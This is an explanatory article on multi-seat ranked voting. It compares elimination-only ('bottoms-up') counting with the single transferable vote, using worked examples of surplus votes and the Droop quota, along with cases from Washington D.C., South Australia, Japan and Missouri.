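# Surplus votes in multi-winner ranked voting: why elimination alone wastes them and how the single transferable vote moves them

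## How do ranked ballots fill one seat, and what changes when there are several?

A ranked ballot lets a voter list the candidates in order of preference. When there is one seat to fill, such as a mayor's or a governor's, these ballots are usually counted by instant-runoff voting (IRV). Officials remove the candidate with the fewest votes, move those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat until somebody has a majority. When there are several seats, as in the Australian Senate, the usual method is the single transferable vote (STV), which also transfers the surplus, meaning the votes a candidate has beyond the number needed to win. How a count handles the surplus can decide who gets the remaining seats. A simpler multi-seat method, which Australians and Americans call "bottoms-up", only removes losing candidates and does not transfer the surplus.

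Portland, Oregon, elects its mayor by IRV and its city council by STV. Under City of Portland's *Ranked Choice Voting*, a section of the city code, voters may normally rank up to six candidates for mayor and up to six for the three council seats in their district. Only the counting differs, because three candidates cannot each hold a majority of the votes as a single winner can.

### One seat

In an IRV count, each ballot counts as one vote for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race, which in the first round is the voter's first preference. A candidate with more than half the votes wins. If nobody has that many, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, move each of that candidate's ballots to the next-ranked candidate still in the race, and count again.

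Suppose 100 voters choose among W, X, Y and Z, and that many of them rank only one or two names:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 41 | W |
| 30 | X, then Y |
| 17 | Y, then X |
| 12 | Z, then Y |

The count takes three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| X | 30 | 30 | 47 |
| Y | 17 | 29 | out |
| Z | 12 | out | out |
| No candidate left | 0 | 0 | 12 |

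W leads at the start but falls short of 51 votes. Z is eliminated, and Z's 12 ballots go to Y. Y then has 29 votes, one fewer than X, so Y is eliminated next. The 17 voters who ranked Y first had ranked X second, so their ballots go to X, who beats W 47 to 41.

The 12 ballots in the bottom row are exhausted, meaning they rank no candidate still in the count. Portland calls such ballots "inactive". Under the City of Portland's *Definitions*, a ballot can become inactive because the voter stopped ranking too early, or gave two candidates the same rank and listed nobody usable below them. If a voter skips a rank, Portland's count moves to the next name. Other places are stricter. According to *Process Ranked Choice Voting Contest*, the documentation for the ballot-counting program RCTab, some rules treat a ballot as exhausted at the first skipped rank and others only after two in a row.

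Exhaustion affects what "majority" means. X won with 47 of the 88 votes still in play, a majority of those votes but not of the 100 people who voted. Portland's code also defines a majority by the votes still in play in each round. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) reports that Mary Peltola, an Alaska Democrat, won an IRV count with 91,265 votes, fewer than the 94,286 needed for a majority of all ballots cast. The paper treats this as a legitimacy problem because supporters promote IRV partly by promising a majority winner.

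Surplus votes, by contrast, cause no trouble when there is one seat. A candidate can win on first preferences alone or after lower rankings are counted, and Alaska's elections of November 2026 included both outcomes. On November 13, with the Senate race still open, Peltola had 138,240 first preferences, or 49.84 percent. She would need the lower rankings only if she finished at half or below (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). She finished at 50.2 percent (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*) and won on first preferences alone. In the House race, Nick Begich needed the ranked tally and won it with 51 percent.

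Once a candidate has more than half the votes, no rival can win, even by receiving every other ballot. San Francisco still keeps removing candidates until two remain, so that the public can see a head-to-head result, but the extra rounds never change the winner, according to RCTab. A candidate with 90 votes out of 100 has 39 more than the 51 needed to win. Those 39 voters lose nothing, because they got their first choice and there is no other seat for their second choice to compete for.

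### Several seats of equal weight

Now suppose 100 voters fill three seats on a council. Each winner gets one seat and one vote in the chamber, however many votes they receive. Five candidates stand. A, B and C are like-minded, and so are D and E.

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 34 | A, B, C |
| 20 | A, C, B |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 22 | D, E |
| 18 | E, D |

A has 54 first-preference votes, D has 22, E has 18, B has 4 and C has 2. With one seat, A would win immediately, and the 3 votes above the 51 needed to win would not matter. With three seats, A's win leaves two to fill, and A's voters have preferences for those too. Of the 54, 34 rank B next and 20 rank C next.

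So it matters how many of the 54 votes A needed. The threshold for winning one of three seats can't be a majority, because each voter has one vote and only one candidate can hold more than half of them. It has to be low enough that three candidates can reach it, but high enough that four cannot.

### The quota

In an election with V votes and k seats, at most k candidates can each hold more than V/(k + 1) votes, because k + 1 such candidates would together hold more than V. Any candidate with more than V/(k + 1) votes is therefore certain to win one of the k seats. The quota is the smallest whole number greater than V/(k + 1), found by dividing the votes by one more than the number of seats, dropping any fraction, and adding one.

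With 100 votes and 3 seats, the quota is 100/(3 + 1) + 1 = 26. If three candidates have 26 votes each, the remaining 22 are too few for a fourth to reach the quota. A quota of 25 would be too low, because four candidates could each have 25 votes and tie for three seats. With one seat the quota is 51, which is a majority, and with four seats it is 21.

The guarantee also holds partway through a count. While four or more candidates remain, the one in last place has at most a quarter of the votes, or 25. A candidate with 26 therefore cannot be last, so a rule that removes the last-placed candidate cannot remove them.

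The formula is named after Henry Droop, an English lawyer, who worked it out in *On Methods of Electing Representatives* (1881) for a system in which each elector has several votes and may give them all to one candidate. In his example, 10,000 electors have 12 votes each and there are 9 seats to fill. One tenth of the 120,000 votes is 12,000, so the quota is 12,001. If nine candidates each get exactly that many, they hold 108,009 votes together, and the remaining 11,991 are too few for a tenth candidate to match any of them. If each of the nine had one vote fewer, 12,000 would remain, enough for a tenth candidate to tie with them.

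Earlier inventors of transferable voting, Thomas Hare in England and the Danish minister Andræ, had chosen a higher quota, dividing votes by seats rather than by seats plus one. Droop objected that this makes winners keep votes that could help another candidate more. He imagined two parties with 360 and 340 supporters, each running four candidates for seven seats. Under the higher quota, a candidate needs 100 votes. Suppose the larger party's first preferences fall 110, 104, 100 and 46. Its three leading candidates keep 100 each and can pass on only 14, so the fourth ends with 60. If the smaller party spreads its votes evenly, at 85 each, all four of its candidates beat 60, and the party with fewer voters takes four seats. Under Droop's quota of 88, the three leaders keep 264 and the fourth gets the other 96. The smaller party's 340 votes cannot put four candidates ahead of that.

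ECANZ's *Proportional Representation Voting Systems of Australia's Parliaments*, an official account by the region's electoral authorities, describes the quota as the number of votes a candidate needs "to be certain of election". In its example of 10,000 votes and 4 seats, the quota is 2,001. A candidate can still win with fewer votes. When two contenders remain for the last seat, both are often below the quota, and the one with more votes wins. Exhausted ballots make this more common, because a multi-seat count normally fixes the quota in the first round while the pool of live votes shrinks in later rounds. A single-seat count, as RCTab describes it, usually recalculates the majority each round.

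Rounding the quota up to a whole vote dates from when clerks moved paper ballots between piles, and it can make a party lose a seat by gaining a supporter. Janson (2011), in *Another Note on the Droop Quota and Rounding*, gives a case with five seats, in which 500 voters rank A, B, C, D, E and 99 vote for F. The rounded quota is 100, and the party of 500 takes all five seats. If that party gains one more voter, the total becomes 600 and the quota rises to 101. Four winners now keep 404 of the party's 501 votes, E is left with 97, and F wins the last seat with 99. Janson recommends using the unrounded figure V/(k + 1) where the count allows fractions of a vote, and requiring a candidate to exceed it, though he adds that the two versions usually elect the same people. In the three-seat example, a candidate would need more than 25 votes instead of at least 26.

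### Surplus and other wasted votes

A candidate's surplus is the number of votes they hold beyond the quota. A poster from the Australian Electoral Commission uses an election with 3,000 votes and 2 seats, where the quota is 1,001. One candidate, Kim, has 1,250 first preferences, so Kim's surplus is 249. In the three-seat example, A's surplus is 54 less 26, or 28, so A's supporters have enough votes to fill a second seat, with two left over.

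In a multi-seat count, a vote is wasted if it helps elect nobody, which can happen in three ways. It can stay with a loser, as the 41 votes for W did. It can exhaust, as the 12 ballots for Z and then Y did. Or it can stay with a winner who did not need it, as 28 of A's 54 votes did.

Not all writers on elections count surplus votes as wasted. Petry, in *How the Efficiency Gap Works*, explains a measure of gerrymandering (drawing district lines to favour a party) that counts both votes for losing candidates and a winner's excess votes as wasted. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, use "wasted" only for votes cast for defeated candidates and list surplus votes separately. They calculate that 21.7 percent of Labour's votes in Britain in 2024 were wasted and 45.2 percent were surplus.

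Surplus figures like that one look very large partly because they are measured from the runner-up's total rather than from a quota. In a British constituency the winner needs one vote more than the runner-up, and analysts count everything above that as surplus. In *A System Out of Step* (2024), the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation, counted 15.9 percent of all votes in the 2024 general election as surplus and another 57.8 percent as votes for losing candidates. In a one-seat race where A has 54 votes and D has 22, A needs only 23 by the British measure and has a surplus of 31. Against the one-seat quota, a majority of 51, the surplus is 3. Officials can apply only the quota while the count is still running, because it is enough to win however everyone else votes, whereas the British measure depends on the final totals.

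Some waste is unavoidable. If three winners each hold 26 of 100 votes, the other 22 voters elect nobody, however the count is done. Ford (2018), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, puts the limit on waste under favourable conditions at just under one vote in k + 1, where k is the number of seats. That is almost half the votes with one seat and almost a quarter with three, and it keeps shrinking as seats are added.

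Whether a ballot exhausts depends mostly on how many candidates the voter chooses to rank, unless the law requires voters to rank them all. ECANZ points out that ballots cannot exhaust where the rules require a full ranking and allow no mistakes. Some exhausted ballots are also a greater loss than others. A voter who ranks only A and sees A win is better off than one whose two choices were both eliminated.

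Of the votes a count could still use, eliminating the weakest candidate frees only those cast for losers, so people who backed a hopeless candidate get a say between the others. Winners' ballots stay where they are, because a winner is never eliminated. Ford points out that if votes move only when somebody is eliminated, half the votes of a candidate with twice the quota have no effect on any seat. In the three-seat example, A starts with 54 votes, more than twice the quota, and will never be in last place, so none of those ballots will ever transfer. B and C, the candidates A's voters want next, have to avoid elimination with only 4 and 2 votes.

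## How does elimination alone strand a popular candidate's votes?

The simplest way to fill several seats from ranked ballots is to run an IRV count and stop it early. In this elimination-only count, officials repeat the following steps:

1. Count each ballot as one vote for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race.
2. If there are no more candidates left than seats, give each of them a seat and stop.
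3. Otherwise, remove the candidate with the fewest votes and go back to step 1.

Elimination alone uses no quota, so there is no surplus to transfer. RCTab's *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation* lists this method, which it calls "bottoms-up", among those used in the United States. Washington, D.C., uses it to elect two citywide (at-large) council members under the *Ranked Choice Voting and Open the Primary Elections to Independent Voters Act* (2024, D.C. Law Library). When officials fill a single seat under the act, they begin every round by checking whether anyone has a majority. For the two at-large seats, they skip that check and look only at how many candidates remain, so nobody wins until the final round, when all the remaining candidates win at once.

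The rule is older in Australia. South Australian councils could use either bottoms-up or proportional representation from 1984 to 1999, and only the proportional method after that (Electoral Reform Society of South Australia, *Local Government Elections Review*, 2004). The state government's *Reforming Local Government in South Australia* (2019) proposed returning to bottoms-up, which it called the "exclusion method", and recommended it as simpler, faster and free of complex counting software. Seattle will use the same count in its primaries, which must have ranked voting by 2027, but only to choose the two candidates who go on to the November election (King County, *Ranked choice voting in Seattle*).

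### Counting the three-seat example

Of the 100 voters in the three-seat example, 60 prefer A, B and C to everyone else, and 40 prefer D and E. The elimination-only count takes three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| D | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| E | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 4 | out |
| C | 2 | out | out |

C is eliminated first, with 2 votes, and both ballots move to A, their next choice. B is eliminated next, with 4 votes, and those ballots also move to A. Three candidates remain for three seats, so A, D and E win. The 60 voters get one seat and the 40 get two. On a council where each member has one vote, D and E can outvote A.

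A finishes with 60 votes when 26 would have been enough. D and E both finish with fewer than 26 but win because nobody is left to compete with them.

The bigger problem is that A's ballots never move, so A's 28 surplus votes never reach B or C. Added to the 6 votes that B and C had of their own, they would have made 34, easily enough for a second seat.

The other problem is that B's and C's ballots go to A, who already has enough votes to win. Under STV, according to RCTab's documentation, a candidate who has won a seat receives no more votes, and later transfers skip to the next name. In an elimination-only count, nobody wins until the end, so A keeps collecting votes. A's excess over the quota grows from 28 to 34 while A's last allies are eliminated for lack of votes.

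In this example, stopping those late transfers would not have saved a seat by itself. If C's 2 ballots had skipped A and gone to B, B would have had 6 votes, still far behind E. But stopping the transfers would have saved a seat if the same 60 voters had split 40 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C, with every C voter ranking A second and B third. C's 9 ballots would then have gone to A, who didn't need them, and B would have been eliminated with 11 votes. If those ballots had skipped A, B would have had 20 votes to E's 18, and E would have been eliminated instead.

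### Washington's two at-large seats

Washington first used the rule in a general election in November 2026, with four candidates on the ballot for the two at-large seats. *Results from Washington, DC’s ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman, 2026) gives preliminary figures in which Oye Owolewa, a Democrat, had 69 percent of first preferences and Elissa Silverman, an independent, had 21 percent. They finished with 75 and 25 percent.

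With two seats, the quota is just over a third of the votes, so Owolewa's surplus was about 36 percent of all first preferences. That was well above the 21 percent Silverman started with, but none of it could affect the other seat.

Eliminating the other candidates then added to Owolewa's votes. Owolewa's share rose from 69 to 75 percent, partly because about 4 percent of voters had ranked neither winner, so their ballots were exhausted and dropped out of the total. About 6 percent more had ranked a losing candidate or a write-in first and one of the winners lower down. On these rounded figures, about half of those ballots went to Owolewa.

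H and Dalton (2026), members of the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, warned of this in *Locked Votes* before the city's June primary. They argued that Democrats would use their whole vote on a candidate who was bound to win, leaving everyone else to choose the other member. In 2024, when each voter could vote for two at-large candidates, about 74 percent voted for the Democrat. H and Dalton were right about the problem but wrong on two details. They put the STV threshold for two seats at a majority, when it is just over a third, so they understated the surplus. They also described the new rule as a single-winner count run twice, but the law provides for one count that stops when two candidates remain. Running IRV twice would have let Owolewa's voters help choose the second member as well.

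O'Gorek (2026) wrote in *Voters Get One Ranked Choice for Two At-Large Seats* that voters could rank both of the candidates they wanted, but each ballot would end up counting toward only one.

Reisman, who writes for FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked voting, defends the result. Reisman says that under the old rules one group of voters could in effect pick both winners, and that this time 96 percent of voters helped elect somebody they had ranked. The first point is fair, since the new rule lets a minority win a seat that a majority could otherwise have taken.

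The 96 percent figure is much less reassuring. In the three-seat example, all 100 ballots end up with a winner, yet the majority gets only one of the three seats. The share of voters who "elected a candidate" can't reveal a surplus, because it counts the 60th vote for A as much as the 18th vote for E.

Owolewa's surplus could have changed the second winner, depending on the second choices on Owolewa's ballots. Silverman led all the remaining candidates combined by about 11 points, and the 36-point surplus was large enough to overturn that lead or widen it. Democrats could not have won both seats, because the city's charter requires the two winners to come from different parties, but Owolewa's voters could have helped decide which of the other candidates joined the council.

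### Lopsided cases

The distortion can be far worse than 60 to 40. Electowiki's *Sequential loser-elimination method*, a page on a wiki about voting systems, gives a two-seat election in which 99 voters rank A and then B, and one voter ranks only C. B has no first preferences and is eliminated first, so A and C win, and one voter out of 100 gets half the seats. STV would elect A and B, because the quota is 34 and A's 65 surplus votes would transfer to B.

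A less extreme case comes from a reader's comment on *South Australian council voting*, an article on the Australian elections blog The Tally Room that criticised the 2019 proposal. Six candidates compete for three seats. The three who favour development have 52, 6 and 4 percent of the vote, and the three who oppose it have 15, 12 and 11 percent. Even if the candidate on 4 percent passes every vote to the ally on 6, that ally reaches only 10 percent, behind the weakest opponent. The side that favours development therefore gets one seat with 62 percent of the vote, while its opponents get two with 38 percent.

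Elimination alone can also leave a seat empty because too few candidates have votes. Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked‐Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, imagines 100 voters, three seats and 26 candidates, A to Z. Fifty-one voters rank the candidates in alphabetical order, and 49 rank them in reverse. A has 51 first-choice votes, Z has 49, and the other 24 have none. Eliminating those 24 transfers no ballots, so A and Z take two seats and, in Santucci's account, the third stays empty.

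The seat stays empty only if officials remove every candidate who has no votes. Under the D.C. act, they break a tie for last place by drawing lots, and they stop once as many candidates remain as there are seats. Applied to Santucci's three seats, that procedure would remove 23 of the 24 candidates with no votes at random and give a seat to the one left.

Santucci considers the vacancy unlikely in practice because parties usually run about as many candidates as they expect to elect. But shorter lists would not fix the underlying problem. If the majority ran only A and B, and the minority only Z and Y, B and Y would both have no votes and a draw would decide which of them got the third seat. Santucci's majority of 51 voters would have an even chance of winning only one of the three seats, whereas STV would give it two.

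### One seat guaranteed, and no more

Still, the rule gives some protection to large solid coalitions, which are groups of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in any order within the set. The 60 voters who put A, B and C on top are one, and the 40 who put D and E on top are another. An elimination-only count always gives at least one seat to a solid coalition with more than V/(k + 1) votes, where V is the number of votes and k the number of seats.

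The coalition's voters ranked all of its candidates ahead of everyone else, so each of their ballots counts for one of those candidates as long as any of them is still in the race. If only one is left, that candidate holds the coalition's entire vote, which is more than V/(k + 1).

Officials eliminate a candidate only while more than k remain, and a candidate with more than V/(k + 1) votes cannot then be in last place. They therefore never eliminate the coalition's one remaining candidate, who wins a seat. Exhausted ballots don't change this, since they only leave fewer votes for the other candidates.

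In the three-seat example, V/(k + 1) is 25, so the group of 60 voters and the group of 40 are each certain of a seat. Santucci sees this as an advantage over rules that let a majority win every seat, and suggests bottoms-up as a possible replacement for those rules where STV and single-seat districts are not politically feasible.

The proof does not extend to a second seat, because it relies on all the coalition's ballots ending up with one candidate. When two of the coalition's candidates are left, one can have nearly all of its votes while the other is in last place.

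Under elimination alone, no coalition, however large, is sure of a second seat if enough rivals each have a vote. Suppose there are k seats, k − 1 voters each back a different rival, and everyone else ranks A first, followed by A's allies. The allies have no first preferences, so officials eliminate them first, and no ballots move. A and the k − 1 rivals then fill the k seats. With 100 voters and three seats, 98 voters get one seat and the other two voters get two. The 99-to-1 election is the same case with two seats. STV guarantees a solid coalition a seat for each quota it holds, if it has enough candidates, so it would give the 98 voters, who hold more than three quotas, all three seats.

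The number of seats a coalition wins beyond its first depends on how both sides' first preferences are spread among their candidates. In each of the four versions of the three-seat example below, 60 voters prefer A, B and C and 40 prefer D and E. When B or C is eliminated, that candidate's ballots go to A.

| A | B | C | D | E | Removed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 18 | C, then B | A, D, E |
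| 41 | 17 | 2 | 22 | 18 | C, then B | A, D, E |
| 39 | 19 | 2 | 22 | 18 | C, then E | A, B, D |
| 54 | 4 | 2 | 37 | 3 | C, then E | A, B, D |

Two voters who rank A above B in the second row rank B above A in the third, and this changes which side wins a seat, although no voter changes sides. In the last row, the majority's first preferences are as lopsided as they were originally, but B wins with 4 votes because the minority's are even more lopsided. Two of the coalition's candidates are safe whatever anyone else does if each has the quota of 26 votes, and 60 voters are enough for that if they divide evenly. Parties can try to arrange such a split, but voters who simply rank their favourite first may never produce one.

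Where no candidate runs far ahead, the damage may be small. To test its proposal, the South Australian government had the state's electoral commission recount the ballots from six council elections by the exclusion method. Only one winner changed, in a ward where six candidates stood for three places. The government said the new winner had significantly more first preferences than the person STV had elected, but this is weak evidence for the rule, because a count that never transfers a winner's ballots tends to favour candidates who start with more first preferences. Six elections are also a small sample, and the reader who commented on the Tally Room article objected that recounting old ballots cannot show how parties and candidates would behave once they got used to the new rule.

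### How close this comes to a single non-transferable vote

The same reader thought that the proposal shared most of the defects of the single non-transferable vote, which the reader called a disaster in Afghanistan. Under that system, each voter marks one candidate, the candidates with the most votes win the seats, and votes never transfer. A party wins only one seat if its supporters all choose the same candidate, and it may win none if they spread their votes over too many.

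Elimination alone closely resembles the single non-transferable vote, because in both systems a ballot that starts with an eventual winner stays there. In the three-seat example, A, D and E have the most first preferences, so a single non-transferable vote would elect the same people. The rankings below A on 54 of the ballots have no effect on the result.

Elimination-only counting differs from a count without transfers in how it treats the supporters of losing candidates. Suppose 45 of 100 voters form a solid coalition behind A, B and C, who have 16, 15 and 14 first preferences, while D, E and F have 20, 18 and 17. If votes could not move, D, E and F would win all three seats, and the coalition would get nothing. In an elimination-only count, C is eliminated first. If all of C's ballots rank A next, B is eliminated second with 15 votes, leaving A with all 45 of the coalition's votes and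 a seat. F is then eliminated with 17, and D and E win the other two seats. Transfers from eliminated candidates therefore help a coalition that would otherwise spread its votes too thinly to win a seat, but not one that has concentrated too many votes on a single candidate.

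## What does elimination without a quota reward voters and parties for doing?

In the three-seat example, the 60 voters who prefer A, B and C win only one seat under elimination alone. They can win two if enough of A's supporters rank B first and A second, because B then outlasts E. The tactic fails if too few or too many switch, and no voter knows how many others are switching.

### Splitting the vote by hand

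Suppose x of A's 54 voters rank B first instead. A then starts with 54 − x votes and B with 4 + x. Officials still eliminate C first, and C's 2 ballots go to A. A now has 56 − x votes, B has 4 + x, D has 22 and E has 18, and one more candidate must be eliminated. The majority wins two seats only if that candidate is E, so A and B must each have more than 18 votes. B does when x is at least 15, and A does when x is at most 37.

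| Voters who switch | A | B | D | E | Goes out | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 4 | 22 | 18 | B | A, D, E |
| 14 | 42 | 18 | 22 | 18 | B or E, by lot | A, D and E or B |
| 15 | 41 | 19 | 22 | 18 | E | A, B, D |
| 26 | 30 | 30 | 22 | 18 | E | A, B, D |
| 37 | 19 | 41 | 22 | 18 | E | A, B, D |
| 38 | 18 | 42 | 22 | 18 | A or E, by lot | B, D and E or A |
| 39 | 17 | 43 | 22 | 18 | A | B, D, E |

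If 39 voters switch, the majority wins only one seat again, and it also loses the candidate whom 54 of the 100 voters liked best.

The other side can narrow the range of switchers that works for the majority. If two of D's voters rank E first, D and E have 20 votes each, and the majority then needs between 17 and 35 switchers. The range cannot get any narrower, because the weaker of two candidates who share 40 votes never has more than 20.

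A voter who alone moves B to the top raises B from 4 votes to 5, which doesn't change the result. The switch helps only if at least 14 others make it too, and if nearly everyone makes it, A loses. So a voter has to guess how safe A is and how many of A's other supporters will switch. Opinion polls help voters judge how safe A is, but they may make it harder to predict how many will switch, since a poll that puts A far ahead reaches all of A's supporters at once.

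Leaving the choice to chance would work much better. If each of the 54 tossed a coin and ranked B first on heads, the number of switchers would fall between 15 and 37 more than 99 times in 100. But if each had only a one-in-four chance of switching, the group would win its second seat less than half the time, so it needs somebody whose instructions nearly all of its voters will follow.

### What parties have to organise

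Parties usually do the work of limiting the number of candidates and dividing first preferences evenly among them, which Santucci calls vote management.

Limiting the number of candidates would not change the result in the three-seat example. If C had never stood, C's 2 voters would have started with A, and the count would have begun at what is now its second round, with B on 4 votes. In a closer contest, the number of candidates can change how many seats a group wins. Suppose 58 voters back A, B and C, who have 20, 19 and 19 first preferences, while 42 voters back D and E, who have 21 each. B and C tie for last place, and C loses the draw. If C's voters all rank A next, A rises to 39 and B is eliminated with 19. If they all rank B next, A is eliminated with 20. Either way, the 58 voters win one seat. They would have won two if they had run only two candidates, with 29 votes each.

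Running fewer candidates also gives a party's supporters less choice within the party, and a party that underestimates its support gives up a seat it could have won.

Dividing the voters is harder. Parties often give all their voters a card recommending the same order, which is bad advice under elimination alone. If all 60 majority voters followed a card listing A, B, C, then A would have 60 votes and B none. The party would have to print different cards for different streets, or find candidates who each have their own following. Santucci mentions a slate of neighbourhood candidates as the normal strategy under STV, where an uneven split does less damage because the count transfers surplus votes.

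Once one party organises in this way, its rivals have a reason to do the same. In Santucci's model, 100 voters fill three seats. One large party has 47 voters, who put A first and B second. Its rival has 46, who put Z first and Y second. The other seven voters back two centrists, N with 4 first preferences and M with 3. If neither large party splits its first preferences, N receives M's ballots and takes the third seat with 7 votes. The table below extends the model to cases where a large party splits its first preferences almost evenly between its top two candidates.

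| | Z's party puts Z first | Z's party splits 23 and 23 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's party puts A first** | A, Z, N win | A, Y, Z win |
| **A's party splits 24 and 23** | A, B, Z win | A, B, Y win |

A's party gets two seats if it splits its vote and one if it doesn't, whatever the rival does. Z's party can take two seats with 46 voters against 47, but only if it splits its vote and A's party doesn't. When both parties split, A's party wins two seats and Z's party one, the same result STV reaches by transferring surpluses on the original ballots. The seven centrists get a seat only when neither party splits its vote.

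### The same tactic in Japan and Taiwan

Parties have long practised this under the single non-transferable vote. In the three-seat example, that system gives the majority two seats when between 15 and 35 of A's voters switch to B. Under elimination alone the range is 15 to 37, because C's 2 ballots transfer to A after C is eliminated.

Japan elected its lower house by the single non-transferable vote from 1947 to 1993, mostly in districts of three to five seats. A party that wanted a majority had to run several candidates in the same district and spread its votes roughly evenly among them. An extra candidate could win the party another seat, but would also compete with its sitting member for the same supporters. After 1958 the Japan Socialist Party, the main opposition, never again ran enough candidates to win a majority even if all of them had been elected. Santucci suggests that a large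 party's failure to coordinate may be the real source of openings for other parties, and refers to a 2012 article by Maeda on how Socialist legislators' pursuit of re-election conflicted with their party's success.

In Taiwan, which elected most of its legislature this way until 2004, parties asked supporters to choose among the nominees by their month of birth or the last digit of their identity card number. This divides a loyal vote evenly without voters having to judge which candidate is safe. It depends on voters caring more about the party than the candidate, since many of them will vote for someone they would not have picked.

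Voters give up slightly less under elimination alone, because they can still rank their real favourite second. In the three-seat example, if a voter moves B above A and B is eliminated, the ballot goes to A. But if B survives, as planned, A never receives it.

### South Australia's two methods

South Australian councils could choose between elimination alone and STV until 1999. The Electoral Reform Society of South Australia dates the choice from 1984, while The Tally Room describes STV as an option since 1985. The law may have been passed in one year and first used in the next, though neither account confirms this.

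Campaigners for STV wanted to end the choice of counting method. In 1992 the newsletter of the Proportional Representation Society of Australia already discussed efforts to replace bottoms-up. The society's *A Brief History of the Society and Its Purpose* (2008) credits the South Australian branch with helping to persuade the state's Liberal government, which, in the Local Government (Elections) Act 1999, made quota-based counting the only method for multi-member council elections. The first elections under the act took place in May 2000, according to Prodirections' *Review of the May 2000 Local Government Elections* (2001), a consultants' report.

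Fifteen years of both methods in one state might have made a good comparison. The Electoral Reform Society of South Australia, the same branch under another name, wrote in 2004 that proportional representation had proved superior in that period. But it had campaigned for one side and gave no results from individual councils to support the claim.

### The 2019 proposal

On 5 August 2019 the South Australian government released a discussion paper that proposed returning to elimination without a quota because the count would be simpler and faster. People had asked for quicker results, and the government also wanted to remove the risk of officials losing access to the counting software. It accepted that the existing method was fair.

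The government seems to have misdescribed the system it wanted to replace. Its paper gives the quota as the formal votes divided by the number of vacancies, which is the older, higher quota that Droop had criticised. According to the society's 2004 submission, 40 percent of the vote guarantees two seats out of four, which fits Droop's quota of just over a fifth but not a quota of a quarter.

The government did not explain how the six elections for its recounts were chosen. The ballots also came from people who had voted under STV and so had little reason to push a safe favourite down their list. A recount of the honest ballots in the three-seat example would elect A, D and E, but a real election under the new rule might elect A, B and D if the majority organised well, or B, D and E if too many of its voters moved A down their lists.

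The Tally Room reader whose example gave opponents of development two of three seats with 38 percent of the vote also noticed a problem with filling vacancies. The discussion paper proposed that if a member left within twelve months of an election, the last candidate excluded from the count could take the seat. In the reader's example, that is the third opponent of development, who had 11 percent. If the pro-development candidate with 52 percent resigned, opponents would hold all three seats. The reader added that someone who wanted this result could offer the member a job that required giving up the council seat.

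Supporters of development could have protected themselves in the usual way, by spreading their votes more evenly. If 10 points of the leader's 52 percent had gone to the second candidate, that candidate would have had 16 percent, then 20 after receiving the third candidate's 4. The opponents' last two candidates would have shared 38 percent, so the weaker one would have had at most 19. But it isn't obvious who would have arranged this. The government noted that formal parties are much less visible in council elections than in state ones. Voting is voluntary and by post, and 32.94 percent of enrolled voters took part in 2018. A candidate's popularity in such an election is hard to predict, and there are few polls.

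The critics were unconvinced by the administrative case. The Tally Room argued that the cost of a proper count is small compared with a council's budget and that the state should help any council that could not afford it. It noted that New South Wales had let councils hire private election providers in 2012, after the bills for the 2008 elections shocked them. The reader pointed out that Australians had run STV elections for over a century, mostly without computers. The reader added that the Northern Territory had considered the same elimination count about ten years earlier and decided against it, partly because of defects that Professor Ben Reilly had described in a paper.

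The Proportional Representation Society of Australia's *2019 News* (2019) reported in November that the campaigners' South Australian branch had made its own submission against the change. Consultation closed on 1 November 2019. The South Australian Government's *Consultation process* records that the wider package of council reforms went to parliament in June 2020 and became law on 17 June 2021, but it does not explain what happened to the counting proposal. The change did not take place. The Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Counting the votes for* names proportional representation as the system for council elections, which are next due on 7 April 2027.

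### Does the rule keep parties off councils?

Some people have defended elimination alone because it penalises a lopsided vote. If a slate's supporters all rank its leader first, the slate will win fewer seats than its support deserves, so candidates have less reason to run as a party ticket. Many voters would rather not have parties on their local council and might accept some unfairness in the count to discourage them.

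The Tally Room replied that a state can get the same result more directly by keeping party groups off the ballot paper or by not letting voters choose a whole party's list with one mark. Local custom can also discourage parties from taking part.

A stronger objection, based on the arithmetic, is that the penalty seems to fall mainly on people who are not organised. A party with a membership list and money for leaflets can tell half of its supporters to rank B first. Neighbours who agree about development and all admire the same long-serving councillor have no way to coordinate like this, so they lose the seat. In the contest above between 47 and 46 voters, two well-organised parties got the same result that STV would have given them. A council elected this way may have fewer crude tickets, but any slate that survives will probably be one that can direct its voters closely. The Tally Room's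 article has no figures on whether tickets were rarer before 1999 in councils that used bottoms-up, so the defence that the system discourages tickets remains untested.

In the method's defence, directing voters takes work, and the popular candidate has to agree to give up first preferences, which may be a lot to ask of someone who could lose as a result. If 39 voters switch in the three-seat example, A is eliminated. A slate of independents who distrust each other might decide that the risk is too great and run separately.

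### Missouri

A proposal in the United States would have put the rule to much larger use. On January 5, 2021, Winston Apple, of Independence, Missouri, filed a petition to amend the state constitution. According to the official summary in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2022 Initiative Petitions*, each congressional district would have elected 13 state legislators together, with no primary, and each voter could have ranked up to 10 candidates. The three winners with the most votes would have become senators and the other ten representatives. Santucci classes the plan as bottoms-up, although the summary states only that the highest totals win and doesn't explain how officials would count the rankings.

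If Santucci's label is right, the plan would have given parties conflicting incentives. With 13 seats, a candidate is certain to win with just over a fourteenth of the votes, or about 7.1 percent, so a party would have wanted to spread its supporters thinly over many candidates. But all of that party's winners might then have finished below a rival's three most popular candidates, who would have taken all the district's Senate seats. Parties would have had to decide how many lower-house seats to give up for Senate seats. Voters would have needed to know which of perhaps dozens of candidates were already safe.

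The Missouri State Auditor's Office's *Fiscal Note (22-007)* (2021) estimated one-time election costs from the change of between $48,000 and $38 million for state and local governments. Nearly all of the upper figure was for replacing every voting machine in the state. South Australia's government had presented elimination alone as the simple option, but voters there already ranked candidates. Missouri would have had to pay for ranked ballots before it could save anything on the count.

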